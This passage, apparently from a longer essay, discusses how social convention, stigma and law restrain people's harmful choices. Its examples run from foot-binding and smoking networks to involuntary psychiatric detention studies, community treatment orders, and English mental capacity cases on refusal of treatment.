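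MacAndrew and Edgerton accepted that alcohol makes people clumsy everywhere. Their claim about conduct probably goes too far, because alcohol also narrows attention, so a drunk person may miss the cues that would normally hold them back. Room (2001), reviewing the research since their book, finds problems with the common contrast between "wet" societies, where drinking is an everyday matter, and "dry" ones, where alcohol is something special. It is therefore hard to say which features of a culture make drunk people peaceful. But if the book is even partly right, habits learned from other people still restrain someone whose judgement has temporarily gone, which pain and abstract reasoning could not easily do.

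### Do people stop smoking together?

*The Collective Dynamics of Smoking in a Large Social Network* (Christakis and Fowler, 2008) traced smoking among 12,067 people in a long-running Massachusetts heart study from 1971 to 2003. Smoking became much rarer over the period, but the remaining clusters of connected smokers stayed about the same size, which suggests that whole groups were quitting together. A person's chance of smoking fell by 67% when their spouse quit, 36% when a friend quit, and 25% when a brother or sister quit. Neighbours had no such effect, which counts against a local explanation, such as a tobacconist closing.

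Friends and spouses may behave alike because similar people choose each other. Two people who are both likely to give up smoking in their forties may become friends in their twenties, and one will quit first without having influenced the other. Ethan Cohen-Cole and Jason Fletcher applied similar methods to American teenagers and found that acne, headaches and even height appeared to spread between friends, until they adjusted for the teenagers' shared surroundings. Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas later showed mathematically that observational data of this kind generally can't separate influence from similarity when the similarity is in unmeasured traits.

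Christakis and Fowler accounted for people's earlier smoking, and a smoker's friends very likely have some influence. But the percentages are not a reliable estimate of the effect of persuading one person to quit. They may also help explain why marriage has no consistent effect on smoking, since a spouse who still smokes sets a poor example.

### Why foot-binding lasted and then stopped

For about a thousand years, many Chinese mothers crippled their daughters by binding their feet. At around six to eight, sometimes younger, a girl had her smaller toes forced under the sole and her feet wrapped tightly day and night, which in the severest form broke the arch. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie, 1996) lists ulcers, gangrene and paralysis among the complications, and repeats an estimate that perhaps one girl in ten died. This was not self-harm, because the people who would normally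 have protected the girls did it to them, mostly out of concern for their future.

Mackie, a political scientist, argues that foot-binding was a self-enforcing convention. Families bound their daughters' feet because they believed no respectable family would accept a bride with natural feet. Even parents who hated the practice would have harmed their daughter's marriage prospects if they alone had given it up. The convention resembles the rule about which side of the road to drive on. Sweden could move from the left to the right in 1967 because everyone switched at once, but a driver who switched early would have risked a crash.

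Mackie uses a diagram from the economist Thomas Schelling to show how a group could escape. Let *x* be the number of other families that leave their daughters' feet natural. A family gets *L(x)* from binding and *R(x)* from not binding. When nobody else has stopped, binding is better, so *L(0)* is greater than *R(0)*. When everyone else has stopped, natural feet are better. Two numbers matter in between:

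$$R(k)=L(0), \qquad R(t)=L(t)$$

The first, *k*, is the size of the smallest group whose members would do as well by stopping together as they did when everyone bound their daughters' feet. The second, *t*, is the tipping point, beyond which any family does better by stopping, whether or not it has promised to. In Mackie's diagram *k* is smaller than *t*, so a group can be large enough for its members to benefit from stopping but too small to change everyone else's behaviour.

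Imperial bans on footbinding in 1665 and 1847 failed. From 1874, reformers formed societies whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet, so that girls with natural feet would have somebody to marry. Reformers also publicized the harm and pointed out that the rest of the world managed without the practice. This made binding less attractive and lowered the tipping point, the number of families that had to abandon it before others would follow, ideally to below the number that had already pledged. One society reached 300,000 members. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919.

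Mackie says that the temptation to break the pledge disappears once a group reaches *k*. On the diagram, however, it should last until *t*, because until then a family would do better by binding its daughter's feet while the others kept their pledges than by keeping its own. The pledges were public, so a family that broke one would have lost its honour, and that may have mattered more than Mackie's account suggests.

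*Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China* (2012) analyses the marriages of 7,314 rural women, who were interviewed in old age. Outside Sichuan, binding made no significant difference to a girl's chance of marrying into a wealthier household. Almost all the women interviewed had married, although only 66% of those who married by 1949 had ever had bound feet. Melissa Brown, an anthropologist who worked on the study, told the Harvard Gazette (2018) that binding did not help the vast majority marry better, "but that's what they believed".

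These figures weaken Mackie's account less than they might seem to, because a convention requires only that people hold the belief, whether or not it is true. The figures also come from the last generations to bind, when many girls had natural feet and a mother-in-law who insisted on bound feet would have had fewer brides to choose from. A mother in Tinghsien in 1889 could not count on that, and she could test the belief only by risking her daughter's marriage prospects. Mackie calls this a belief trap.

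The evidence counts more strongly against Mackie's explanation of why footbinding ended. The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates interviewed just under 1,800 women. Bossen told CNN (2017) that binding kept girls sitting still at tedious handwork and died out when factory-made cloth made that work worthless. Bossen and Gates's book, *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, quotes a woman whose mother bound her feet in a buckwheat field, told her that nobody would want her with big feet, made her walk home and sat her down to spin. *Economic correlates of footbinding* (Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips, 2018) found that girls who did handicraft work were more likely to have bound feet, and that women who had heard of a ban as girls were no less likely to have had theirs bound.

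In response to an early version of Gates's work, Mackie argued that the two explanations were compatible, and that reformers could have influenced villagers indirectly through the elite. This is possible, but Gates's interviewees almost never remembered hearing propaganda against foot-binding. The pledge societies probably did more to end foot-binding in the cities than in the villages, where the collapse of home spinning seems a better explanation.

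Footbinding was hard for one person to resist. A woman from Sichuan, born in 1915, recalled that her father had beaten her mother for crippling her. Her mother and grandmother still insisted on binding her feet so that she could find a mother-in-law. Her mother gave up only when her daughter was fifteen and still refusing. By then the argument no longer mattered, because the family had arranged for the girl to marry her cousin.

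### Shame and treatment

Stigma is disapproval that attaches to a person, so that others think less of an "alcoholic" even when he is sober. It can keep people from getting help. The 2015 review *What is the impact of mental health-related stigma on help-seeking?* by Sarah Clement and colleagues covered 144 studies and found that stigma deterred people from seeking help to a small to moderate degree, and that they worried especially about others finding out. In a 2010 analysis of a large American survey, Katherine Keyes and colleagues found that people with alcohol disorders were less likely to have had treatment if they thought the public looked down on people like them. Most of this evidence is correlational, so part of the link may arise because treatment leads people to think better of the public. The studies also usually measure whether people seek help rather than how long they wait.

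Some defenders of stigma reply that it prevents people from starting. The ethicist Ronald Bayer argued in 2008 that public health experts had been too quick to assume that stigma is always counterproductive, since smoking had declined while smokers were becoming less respectable. Taxes, advertising bans and news about cancer came at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline was due to shame. But the reply is plausible, and it doesn't contradict the evidence on treatment, because shame could keep a teenager from starting to smoke and still lead someone who is already dependent to hide the habit rather than quit.

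If everyone at a building firm despises drunks, an apprentice may decide not to drink at lunchtime, but a foreman with vodka in his flask may decide not to tell the company doctor. The firm could deter drinking while discouraging the foreman less from seeking help if it condemned drinking on the scaffolding but treated a request for help as respectable. The foreman would still have to believe that his workmates saw the difference.

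## How does medicine act on people who do not ask for help?

The foreman with vodka in his flask knows he has something to hide, but other people who need a doctor see no reason to call one because their illness has impaired the judgement they would need to recognize it. In psychosis, a person loses touch with reality, for example by hearing voices or holding a false belief that no evidence can change. A man who is certain that his neighbours are spying on him will call the police about them. If his sister suggests a psychiatrist instead, he may conclude that she is working with the neighbours.

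Psychiatrists say that people who don't recognise their own illness have poor insight. Estimates of how many people with schizophrenia have poor insight vary with the definition, but they commonly start at around half. Similarly, in recent rounds of the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, a yearly US government survey, well over nine in ten adults with an untreated substance use disorder didn't think they needed treatment. Some of them have mild problems and may be right, and others know what drinking is doing to them but would rather carry on, so the survey doesn't show that nine in ten have lost their judgement.

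The sister can notice that her brother is ill, but she can't confine him to a ward or medicate him against his will. Every US state has a law that lets somebody do so. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) cites an estimate of 1.2 million involuntary hospitalizations a year, about the number of people in American prisons.

### From a phone call to a ward

In Pennsylvania, the sister would call a public hotline and tell a government delegate what she had seen and heard. The delegate considers whether she witnessed it herself and whether it suggests a danger to her brother or to others. Delegates certify 84% of these calls, and the police can then take the person to an emergency department. Doctors and police officers can certify a case without a delegate.

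Relatives and friends started 48.8% of the cases that Emanuel and colleagues studied, police officers 22.5% and medical staff 17.5%.

At the hospital, a doctor has two hours to examine the brother and decide whether mental illness currently makes him a danger to himself or anyone else. This is a separate legal question from whether he can still make his own medical decisions. About 42% of cases go to the area's main psychiatric hospital, where a psychiatrist decides. Elsewhere, an emergency doctor can detain someone without a formal psychiatric opinion.

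The detention lasts up to five days. Doctors on the ward, who had no part in the original decision, can ask a court to extend it, and a hearing usually takes place about three days after the examination. A magistrate can extend the stay by up to 20 days, and further extensions can last up to 90 or 180 days. Of the 16,630 people in the study, doctors detained 78%, and 63% of those detentions ended within five days. Almost everyone leaves with a referral to outpatient care, which is voluntary.

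This procedure divides the five steps of correction among people who mostly don't know each other. The sister notices the problem, a delegate and an emergency doctor judge it, and the police intervene. A separate team on the ward restores the brother, often in less than a week. The law also sets a deadline for handing back control by requiring the hospital to release him after five days unless a court extends his stay. The retired man with the sleeping tablets would have had no such deadline to protect him if his wife had kept managing his pills.

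The doctor's judgement is the least certain part. Pim Welle, a co-author of the study and chief data scientist at the human services department of Pittsburgh's Allegheny County, asked a doctor how often he finished one of these examinations feeling sure of his decision. The doctor paused and said "rarely", Welle recalled in *Q&A with Pim Welle on the New York Fed Staff Report*, an interview with the psychiatrist Awais Aftab.

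### Strict doctors and lenient doctors

Emanuel and colleagues compared people doctors detained with people doctors released, and found no significant difference in violent-crime charges or in deaths by suicide or overdose. This doesn't show whether detention helps, because doctors try to detain the people at greatest risk. Detention could have done nothing, or it could have lowered very ill people's risk to that of the people released.

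The researchers therefore relied on doctors' disagreement about whom to detain. After allowing for where and when they worked, doctors near the lenient end detained 64% of the people they examined, and doctors near the strict end detained 93%. One doctor detained 11%, and 46 detained everyone. A doctor who finishes with one patient takes the most urgent case waiting, so chance largely determines whether a patient gets a strict or a lenient doctor.

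Suppose that a thousand people see a doctor who detains 64%, and another thousand, similar in every way, see a doctor who detains 93%. The strict doctor detains 290 more people. If three more people in the strict doctor's thousand die, those extra detentions are the likely cause:

$$\text{effect of detention}=\frac{\text{extra deaths}}{\text{extra detentions}}=\frac{3}{290}\approx 1\ \text{percentage point}$$

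The 290 are judgement-call patients, whom the strict doctor would detain and the lenient one would release. Both doctors would detain 640 of the other patients and release 70, so those patients can't account for the difference in deaths. Nobody can identify the 290, because each patient sees only one doctor. Economists call this method an instrumental-variable design and have used it widely to study judges, whose sentences also vary in severity.

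In the real data, when a doctor's tendency to detain was ten percentage points higher, a patient's chance of detention rose by 8.3 points and the chance of death by suicide or overdose within three months rose by about 0.08 points. Dividing the second rise by the first implies that detention raised the chance of death by about 1.0 percentage point. The paper's text misleadingly attributes that whole one-point rise to a ten-point increase in the doctor's tendency, which would make detention roughly ten times as dangerous as the paper's own table of results implies.

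Without detention, an estimated 1.1% of judgement-call patients would have died by suicide or overdose within three months. Detention almost doubled this risk, from about 11 deaths per 1,000 patients to about 21. The standard error is 0.4 percentage points, so the data are compatible with about 2 to 18 extra deaths per 1,000. Over a year, the estimated increase in risk grows to 2.4 percentage points.

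Detention also raised the share of judgement-call patients charged with a violent crime within three months, from 3.3% to 5.9%, with a similarly wide margin of error. A charge isn't proof of a crime, and the police might watch someone more closely after a detention. Among people whom the police had referred, detention had no apparent effect on charges. Emanuel and colleagues suspect that officers sometimes arrest people whom doctors release, which would hide any harm detention does in that group.

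### What detention takes away

Someone who misses five days of work without explanation may lose their job, and detained people rarely get a chance to call their employer first. Among patients whom some doctors would detain and others would release, those released earned an average of $1,253 in the quarter after the evaluation, counting the majority who earned nothing. Detention reduced this by an estimated $1,128, or about 90%. Emanuel and colleagues describe the loss as 19% because they compare it with the earlier earnings of everyone in the sample who had a job. The true loss could be as low as about $160, and the researchers could match employment records for fewer than half of the sample.

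Detention also led more people to use homeless shelters. Among those who had not stayed in one in the previous year, the share using a shelter rose by 1.5 percentage points in the first month. Some may have been unable to pay rent, while others may not have wanted to return to the home they shared with the person who had made the call, or may not have been welcome there.

If a job and a home were helping someone cope, detention may have removed more protection than it supplied. A job can restrain someone much as family obligations do in Umberson's theory. This explanation is plausible, but the study shows only that detention affects jobs, housing and deaths, not that the lost jobs and housing caused the deaths. Among people who stayed no longer than five days, detention still appeared to increase the risk of death, although their earnings did not fall significantly.

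The extra deaths built up over several months after release. If they had happened because people lost their tolerance for drugs on the ward and then overdosed when they returned to their usual amount, they should have clustered soon after release. Detention also did not noticeably increase outpatient care or the number of antipsychotic prescriptions people filled. A hospital stay that disrupts someone's life might still be worthwhile if it led to lasting treatment, but for these patients it apparently did not.

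It is less clear whether the evaluation itself does harm. Being taken to hospital by the police could frighten someone or turn them against the relative who called the hotline. Delegates also differ in strictness, certifying between 73% and 95% of calls, so the researchers applied the same method to them. They found no significant effect of the evaluation on deaths or charges, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

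### Freddie deBoer's objections

The writer Freddie deBoer believes that forced treatment saved his life, and he wants to make it easier to impose. In *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, he calls the study irresponsible and demands its retraction.

One of deBoer's objections is that detained people were sicker to begin with. In the current version of the study, 45% of detained patients with available medical records had a serious mental illness, compared with 29% of those released. DeBoer compares this to giving antibiotics only to people with severe infections and then blaming the drug when they recover more slowly than people with colds. This would be a good objection to comparing detained patients with released ones, but the study's main result compares the patients of strict and lenient doctors. If chance decides who sees whom, both kinds of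 doctor should get equally sick patients.

DeBoer doubts that chance decides which doctor sees which patient. He suggests that doctors might avoid certain patients, or that strict doctors might work the shifts when the most disturbed people arrive. A reader who works nights in another emergency department commented that doctors there can choose their cases, and that several ask for the psychiatric and drug-related ones while others ask to avoid them. Doctors would bias the study by choosing among these patients, but not by avoiding all of them.

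Emanuel and colleagues compared doctors only within the same hospital, month and time of day. They used only people's first evaluations, because hospitals sometimes try to send returning patients to a doctor they know. Patients' recorded characteristics helped to predict whether they would be detained, but not how strict their doctor was. DeBoer replies that such records miss the severity of symptoms, which matters most. This worry is reasonable, but the earnings data offer modest evidence against it. The estimated gap in earnings was only $63 in the quarter before the evaluation, when detention could not yet have affected earnings, though the margin of error is several hundred dollars.

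He also argues that a strict doctor doesn't always detain everyone a lenient doctor would, because one might worry most about suicide and another about aggression. In that case, the simple division into 640, 290 and 70 would not hold. Welle answered in the interview with Aftab that doctors who were strict with one kind of patient also tended to be strict with others. The researchers got similar results when they measured strictness separately for people who had and hadn't attempted suicide. Individual exceptions must exist, but they would have to be common and mostly in one direction to produce the main result.

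DeBoer's point that doctors do more than decide whom to detain is harder to dismiss. Doctors who prefer to release people might also be more likely to spend 20 minutes calming them down and finding them a clinic. Some of the benefit of that help would then be mistaken for a benefit of release. A different team takes over once a patient is detained, which removes this problem for detained patients but not for released ones. Medicaid records weaken the objection somewhat, because they show no sign that released patients used more outpatient care, but Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, covered only about a quarter of the sample.

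The number of deaths is small, as deBoer says. Welle replied that a sample too small to detect an effect wouldn't have produced statistically significant results. That is a weak defence, because when a study can only just detect an effect, its significant estimates tend to be too large. The direction of the result is more credible than the claim that the risk doubles.

The researchers removed all voluntary admissions from their data, which may be a more serious problem, though deBoer doesn't raise it. Some patients agree to enter hospital voluntarily after a doctor declines to detain them. If these patients were at higher risk than those who went home, removing them would make the lenient doctors' remaining patients look healthier and detention look more harmful than it is. The similarity in recorded characteristics suggests that the distortion isn't large, but an analysis that included these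 patients would be a better test.

### Patients whom every doctor would admit

The result applies only to judgement-call patients, who made up about 43% of the people evaluated. It does not cover a patient whom every doctor in Pittsburgh would detain, such as someone in a severe psychotic episode who is about to attack a stranger. The researchers' *Frequently Asked Questions* about the study states that it would be wrong to conclude that all involuntary hospitalizations do more harm than good.

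The study excludes many of the patients for whom the case for outside help is strongest. Among people with available medical records, judgement-call patients were less likely to have a serious mental illness than detained patients as a whole. The study also excludes people doctors had evaluated before, so it provides little evidence about, for example, a woman with schizophrenia who stops her medication every year and doesn't believe she is ill.

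Allegheny County's doctors also detain 78% of the people they examine, an unusually large share. In 2012, a mentally ill man killed people at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital after staff had considered having him evaluated, and the researchers think this influenced later decisions. The county's doubtful cases may therefore be people whom doctors elsewhere would readily send home. In a place that detained fewer people, the doubtful cases would probably be more seriously ill, and detention might help them.

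DeBoer fears that campaigners will ignore these limits and use the study against forced treatment in general. He lists people killed by patients whom doctors had let go. He accuses Aftab of doing this in an essay headlined *Groundbreaking Analysis Upends Our Understanding of Psychiatric Holds*. But Aftab's recommendation fits the evidence fairly well. He wants doctors to detain someone only if they are certain and think their colleagues would agree, whereas American doctors usually learn to admit the patient when in doubt.

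Aftab thinks liability explains this habit. A doctor may be sued if a patient dies after being released, but nobody sues when a detained patient loses a job and dies three months after leaving the ward. The doctor may therefore detain someone mainly to avoid blame.

A doctor working alone would find Aftab's rule difficult to follow because they can only guess what colleagues would do. North Carolina requires two doctors to agree within 24 hours, according to Welle's interview with Aftab. This requirement would still allow doctors to detain a patient whom every doctor would detain, and it would prevent some doubtful detentions. However, detention can then last ten days before a judge reviews an extension, twice as long as in Pennsylvania. Researchers would need to compare outcomes in the two states to know whether the second opinion is worth it.

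### Suicide after release in Sweden

Sweden's law more directly addresses poor insight. It allows involuntary care when someone has a severe mental disorder, has an indispensable need for psychiatric care, and refuses it or can't consent. Doctors consider danger, but it isn't required. *Suicide after involuntary psychiatric care* (Grossmann, Johansson and colleagues, 2025) followed all 72,275 people who left such care between 2010 and 2020, for a median of 4.4 years. During that time, 2,104 of them (2.9%) died by suicide, including deaths of uncertain intent.

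The risk of suicide was highest just after discharge. In the first month, the rate was 2,941 per 100,000 person-years, or about one death for every 400 patients that month, compared with an average rate of 738 over five years. The patients' risk was about 198 times that of the general population in the first month and 56 times over five years.

These figures can't show that detention caused any of the deaths, so they don't confirm the American result. Doctors detain people partly because they seem likely to kill themselves, so we would expect a high suicide rate afterwards even if detention saved many lives. Karolinska Institutet's *High risk of suicide after involuntary psychiatric care* (2025), the university's announcement of the study, describes involuntary treatment as a marker of risk and warns against treating it as a cause.

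The comparison with other psychiatric inpatients is more informative. In the first month after release, people who had been in involuntary care had almost the same suicide rate as psychiatric inpatients in general (a ratio of 1.02). Over five years, their rate was 57% higher. If compulsion were driving many people to suicide, one might expect the gap to be widest soon after release. But involuntary patients may have been more ill, and the comparison group included some involuntary patients, which would make any difference look smaller.

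Patients with schizophrenia and related disorders, the group best known for poor insight, had one of the lowest suicide risks in the Swedish study. Those with personality or substance use disorders had higher risks. This is another reason to doubt that one finding about detention will apply to everyone doctors detain.

The Swedish patients spent almost four weeks in hospital on average, much longer than most of those in Pennsylvania, and were still in great danger when they left. *Beyond risk*, an article on hospitalization for suicidal people, reports that the length of a stay doesn't change the high risk after discharge, though it still describes a use for hospital in acute psychosis. Grossmann and colleagues suggest that staff agree on a safety plan with patients before they leave, check on them after a week, and make sure they have somewhere to live. Securing housing would also address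 one of the harms that Emanuel and colleagues found.

### Compulsory treatment at home

A person with psychosis may recover in hospital, stop taking medication after going home, and become ill again. More than 70 jurisdictions have introduced community treatment orders to prevent such relapses. The patient lives at home but usually has to take medication and see a clinical team, which can quickly recall them to hospital. These orders typically apply to people with limited insight who have been in compulsory care before. The Pennsylvania study provides the least evidence about this group.

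Unlike emergency detention, community orders have gone through randomized trials. The largest British one, the Oxford Community Treatment Order Evaluation Trial (OCTET), recruited 333 patients with psychosis who were about to leave compulsory hospital care. *Community treatment orders* (Burns and Molodynski, 2014) reports that the researchers wanted to compare an order with voluntary care but could not legally discharge the second group outright. Those patients instead went home on short leave while still formally detained. The median length of compulsion was 8 days on leave and 183 days on an order.

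After a year, 36% of patients in each group had returned to hospital, and equally quickly. The difference in total days in hospital was not statistically significant. Two earlier American trials had also found no reduction in readmissions. Six months of legal control over where and how patients lived apparently had no benefit that could justify it.

More than a fifth of the OCTET patients didn't receive the treatment they were assigned, including 35 assigned to a community treatment order who never had one and 40 assigned to leave from hospital who went straight onto an order. These departures would make the groups look more alike than they should. Without these patients, readmission was 35% with an order and 39% without, still not a significant difference, though patients on orders spent less time in hospital. That comparison is less reliable, because removing patients after randomization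 can leave two groups that differ in other ways.

In *OCTET does not demonstrate a lack of effectiveness for community treatment orders*, Curtis (2014) argues that the trial studied the wrong patients and that its psychiatrists probably didn't use their powers assertively. This may be partly right, since psychiatrists who were convinced that a patient needed an order had good reason not to leave the choice to chance. Some told the OCTET team that they had seen orders work and would not enter any more patients. Burns and Molodynski point out that a psychiatrist can't tell whether orders work by watching individual patients, because some would have stayed well without one.

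The claim that nobody enforced the orders is less convincing. *Recall of patients on community treatment orders over three years* (Rugkåsa, Yeeles and colleagues, 2016) followed 198 of the trial's patients and found that clinicians had recalled 40% of them to hospital.

Barnett, Matthews and colleagues (2018), in *Compulsory community treatment to reduce readmission to hospital*, reviewed 41 studies, including non-randomized ones, and found no consistent evidence that compulsory treatment orders reduce readmissions or shorten hospital stays. The randomized trials do suggest that people under compulsory treatment were less likely to become victims of crime. Kisely, Campbell and O'Reilly (2017), in *Compulsory community and involuntary outpatient treatment for people with severe mental disorders*, could not tell whether this was due to the compulsion or to more intensive treatment, and they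 rated the evidence as low to moderate in quality.

An order obliges the patient to accept care and may also oblige the service to provide it. *Psychiatric Risk Governance Across Jurisdictions*, a comparative review, suggests that this duty on services could account for most of the apparent benefit. New York reported some of the largest falls in hospital use, but at first only patients on orders could get the most intensive support there. In OCTET, both groups saw their clinical teams equally often, typically two or three times a month, and legal compulsion added very little. An order might still help where clinics would otherwise neglect the patient, although a government could fund the visits without restricting the patient's freedom.

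*Geographical variation in compulsory mental health care* (Hofstad, 2024) describes a plan to study compulsory hospital care in Norway using differences in how readily providers turn to compulsion, much as Emanuel and colleagues used differences between strict and lenient doctors. The outcomes will include self-harm, deaths, violent crime and employment. If detention also harms patients in Norway whom some doctors would detain and others would not, it will be harder to attribute the American result to Pittsburgh's high detention rate.

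Even the OCTET patients, who clinicians thought needed close monitoring, often had no psychiatrist who knew them well. Fewer than a quarter kept the same consultant psychiatrist for the whole year, and some had as many as five. A psychiatrist who has met a patient twice will struggle to tell a relapse from a bad week, and a patient who doubts being ill has little reason to believe a stranger. Burns and Molodynski want psychiatrists to stop imposing new orders outside research and to concentrate on building lasting, trusting relationships with patients. OCTET is good evidence for the first proposal, but it didn't test the second.

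## When may someone else decide for a person, and how is that power checked?

Even a psychiatrist who knows a patient well has to work out whether a refusal of treatment is a symptom or a choice. In 2015 a London court faced this question about a woman it called C. By her daughters' account, C had built her life around her looks, men and money. Within a year she had treatment for breast cancer and lost her partner, her business and her home. She took an overdose and then needed dialysis until her kidneys recovered. One of her doctors put the chance of recovery at 85% to 95%. C refused the dialysis, knowing she would probably die within days.

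C's refusal looks the same whether a disorder had damaged her judgement or she simply valued different things from her doctors. In the first case, letting her refuse would mean abandoning her. In the second, treating her would mean repeatedly sedating a sane woman because other people disliked her reasons.

### The four-part test

England's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which also applies in Wales, is concerned with how a person decides and not with what they decide. Decision-making capacity, under the Act, is the ability to do four things:

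1. *Understand* the relevant information, including the likely consequences of each option. Someone who needs simple words or pictures can still pass.
2. *Retain* it for long enough to decide, even if they forget it soon afterwards.
3. *Use or weigh* it in reaching the decision.
4. *Communicate* the decision by speech, signs or any other means.

A person who can't do one of these lacks capacity, but only if the cause is an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. Anyone who doubts a person's capacity has to show that the person more likely than not lacks it. They must first take all practicable steps to help the person decide, and they can't treat an unwise decision as proof.

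Helping a person decide sometimes changes the decision. When C refused dialysis in September 2015, her father and a friend intervened, someone spent an hour discussing her condition and prospects with her, and she agreed to continue. She refused again that autumn, and the hospital went to court.

Capacity is also specific to a particular decision at a particular time. 39 Essex Chambers' *Table of Anorexia Cases* (2024) includes the case of Ms X, who had anorexia and drank heavily. A court found that she lacked capacity to decide about her anorexia treatment. Her doctors thought she could still weigh decisions about alcohol, because her drinking varied with events and she seemed to choose when to drink.

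Everyone agreed that C could understand, remember and communicate, so the dispute was about whether she could "use or weigh" information. Two psychiatrists thought she couldn't, because she insisted that she wouldn't recover and couldn't picture a future in which she had. The judge in *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C and V*, MacDonald (2015), disagreed. C had told other people that she knew she could get better. Her doctors had also been less consistently optimistic than the psychiatrists assumed. The day before one refusal, a doctor told her that nobody could predict how long recovery would take or how complete it would be. C also had other reasons for refusing treatment, including pain, exhaustion and fear of lifelong dialysis. MacDonald concluded that she had considered the good prognosis and given it no weight, which the law allows. The court therefore had no power to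 interfere, and C died about two weeks later.

If C had lacked capacity, the judge would have had to decide what was in her best interests, taking account of her wishes, her values and her family's views. The wishes of a person who lacks capacity still count, but a judge can decide that other considerations outweigh them. The judge might still have decided against dialysis, because doctors would have had to sedate C almost to unconsciousness at least every five days, with a risk of bleeding whenever they replaced a tube she had pulled out. A few weeks before C's case, the Court of Protection decided *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015), in which an elderly man with schizophrenia refused to let surgeons amputate an infected leg. The judge met him, found that he lacked capacity, and still ruled against the operation.

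### Anorexia and the weighing of reasons

MacDonald's distinction between giving a fact no weight and being unable to weigh it is clear in principle, but two patients on opposite sides of it may say the same words. Owen, Szmukler and colleagues (2013), in *Decision-making capacity for treatment in psychiatric and medical in-patients*, expect conditions such as dementia to affect mainly understanding. An assessor can test understanding by asking the patient to explain the treatment back, but anorexia often leaves understanding intact.

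Serjeants' Inn Chambers' *An NHS Foundation Trust v AB* (2020) describes a woman who knew that she would die of malnutrition without tube feeding and could say so clearly. The hospital trust argued that her desire to be thin counted for so much in her thinking that she couldn't really decide. The judge agreed that she lacked capacity, but ruled against forcing her to be tube-fed.

C gave her prognosis no weight and passed the test, while AB gave thinness too much weight and failed. The law lets people weigh things as they like, so something else must explain the difference. It may be whether a person's reasons fit the values they held before the illness. C's daughters could testify that her reasons were typical of her. But Patricia, as the court called her, has had anorexia since she was about ten and was never a healthy adult, so this comparison can't be made for her.

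Another candidate is whether the choice serves the person's own aims. C no longer wanted to live, so her refusal was at least consistent with her aims. Patricia says she wants to live, walk unaided and travel, but she refuses the food that would let her do so. This seems the better reason for thinking she can't weigh the decision, though it wouldn't apply to a patient who sincerely says she would rather die than gain weight.

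In 2023 a judge concluded that Patricia probably lacked capacity but ordered doctors not to force-feed her. She had endured it six times with no lasting benefit, and she had begun to eat more, as she had promised. The improvement didn't last, and specialist units were reluctant to take her because the order barred them from using force as a last resort. By March 2025 she was close to death, and her parents and aunt asked the court to reconsider. Arbuthnot (2025), in *Patricia's Father & Ors v Patricia*, concluded that the earlier order had placed an "impossible burden" on her, since it required her to agree to treatment that her anorexia prevented her from accepting. Arbuthnot lifted the order, but called the balance of harm and benefit nearly equal, and the doctors who knew Patricia best doubted that force-feeding would work.

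### Mill's unsafe bridge

The philosopher John Stuart Mill, whom MacDonald quotes in C's case, thought that some interference doesn't reduce a person's liberty. In *On Liberty* (1859), he imagines a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. A passer-by may seize the man and turn him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If a fall is possible but not certain, Mill would warn the person and let them choose, unless they are a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think properly.

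The American philosopher Joel Feinberg accepted soft paternalism and rejected hard paternalism in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism allows others to stop people from harming themselves when the choice isn't really their own, because they are misinformed, confused, coerced or ill, and to delay them long enough to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism allows others to override an informed and competent adult's free choice for that adult's own good.

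The Mental Capacity Act largely follows Feinberg. The hospital could ask a court to examine C's reasons. But C knew the danger of refusing treatment, and once the judge found that the decision was hers, treating her would have been hard paternalism.

Feinberg also wanted stronger evidence that a choice was voluntary when the harm was graver and harder to reverse. This is sensible, but it means that the outcome matters after all. An unwise choice can't prove that someone lacks capacity, but it often determines whether anyone assesses their capacity. Doctors have little reason to test patients who agree with them. When C refused cancer medication because it made her fat, nobody seems to have questioned her capacity. Doctors questioned it later, when refusing treatment was about to kill her.

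Some philosophers defend hard paternalism. In *A New Normative Defense of Hard Paternalism*, Pope argues from its benefits and would allow it only when seven conditions all hold. One advantage of this view is that a hard paternalist has to admit to overriding a real choice and show that the benefit is worth it, whereas a soft paternalist may be tempted to call any sufficiently disastrous choice involuntary. But somebody must decide what counts as a benefit, which is what C and her doctors disagreed about.

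### Do patients approve afterwards?

In 1975 the psychiatrist Alan Stone proposed what became known as the "thank you" theory. Under it, doctors could treat someone by force if a serious, treatable illness left them unable to make a competent decision, and if a reasonable person would give up some freedom for the likely benefit. Once well, the patient should be grateful, as a man stopped from crossing an unsafe bridge would be when he saw it collapse.

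In *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after 1 and 3 months*, Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues asked involuntary patients in 11 European countries to rate how right their admission had been, from 0 to 10. After one month, 55% gave a score above the midpoint, and after three months 63% did. The three-month figure ranged from 46% to 86% between countries, with the most negative views in England. The researchers initially interviewed only half of the eligible patients, and the angriest may have been the least willing to talk.

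Some of these patients approved from the start. In *Psychiatric patients' attitudes towards being hospitalized*, a Norwegian study, nearly a third of involuntary patients said soon after admission that they wanted to be in hospital. Stone's theory concerns the others. *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* reports that 33 of 64 patients who had denied needing hospital said a month or two after discharge that they had needed it. *A study of enforced treatment in relation to Stone's "thank you" theory* (Beck and Golowka, 1988) followed just under 40 involuntary patients who had doubted the value of their stay, and 15 of them found it helpful by the time they left. So roughly half of the patients whom doctors overrule later agree with the doctors.

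Most involuntary patients come to think their detention was justified but do not express gratitude for it, according to *Perceived Coercion and Change in Perceived Need for Admission*. In *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, two-thirds of South African patients recognized at discharge that they had needed hospital, but only a little over a third were pleased to have gone.

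The treatment itself could produce the approval that Stone's test requires. A treatment that made people docile, for example, would pass easily. Patients may also say what they think will get them released, or find it easier to believe that a frightening experience was for their own good. Psychiatrists tend to count agreement with the diagnosis as insight, so a patient may need to approve of the treatment to be considered well.

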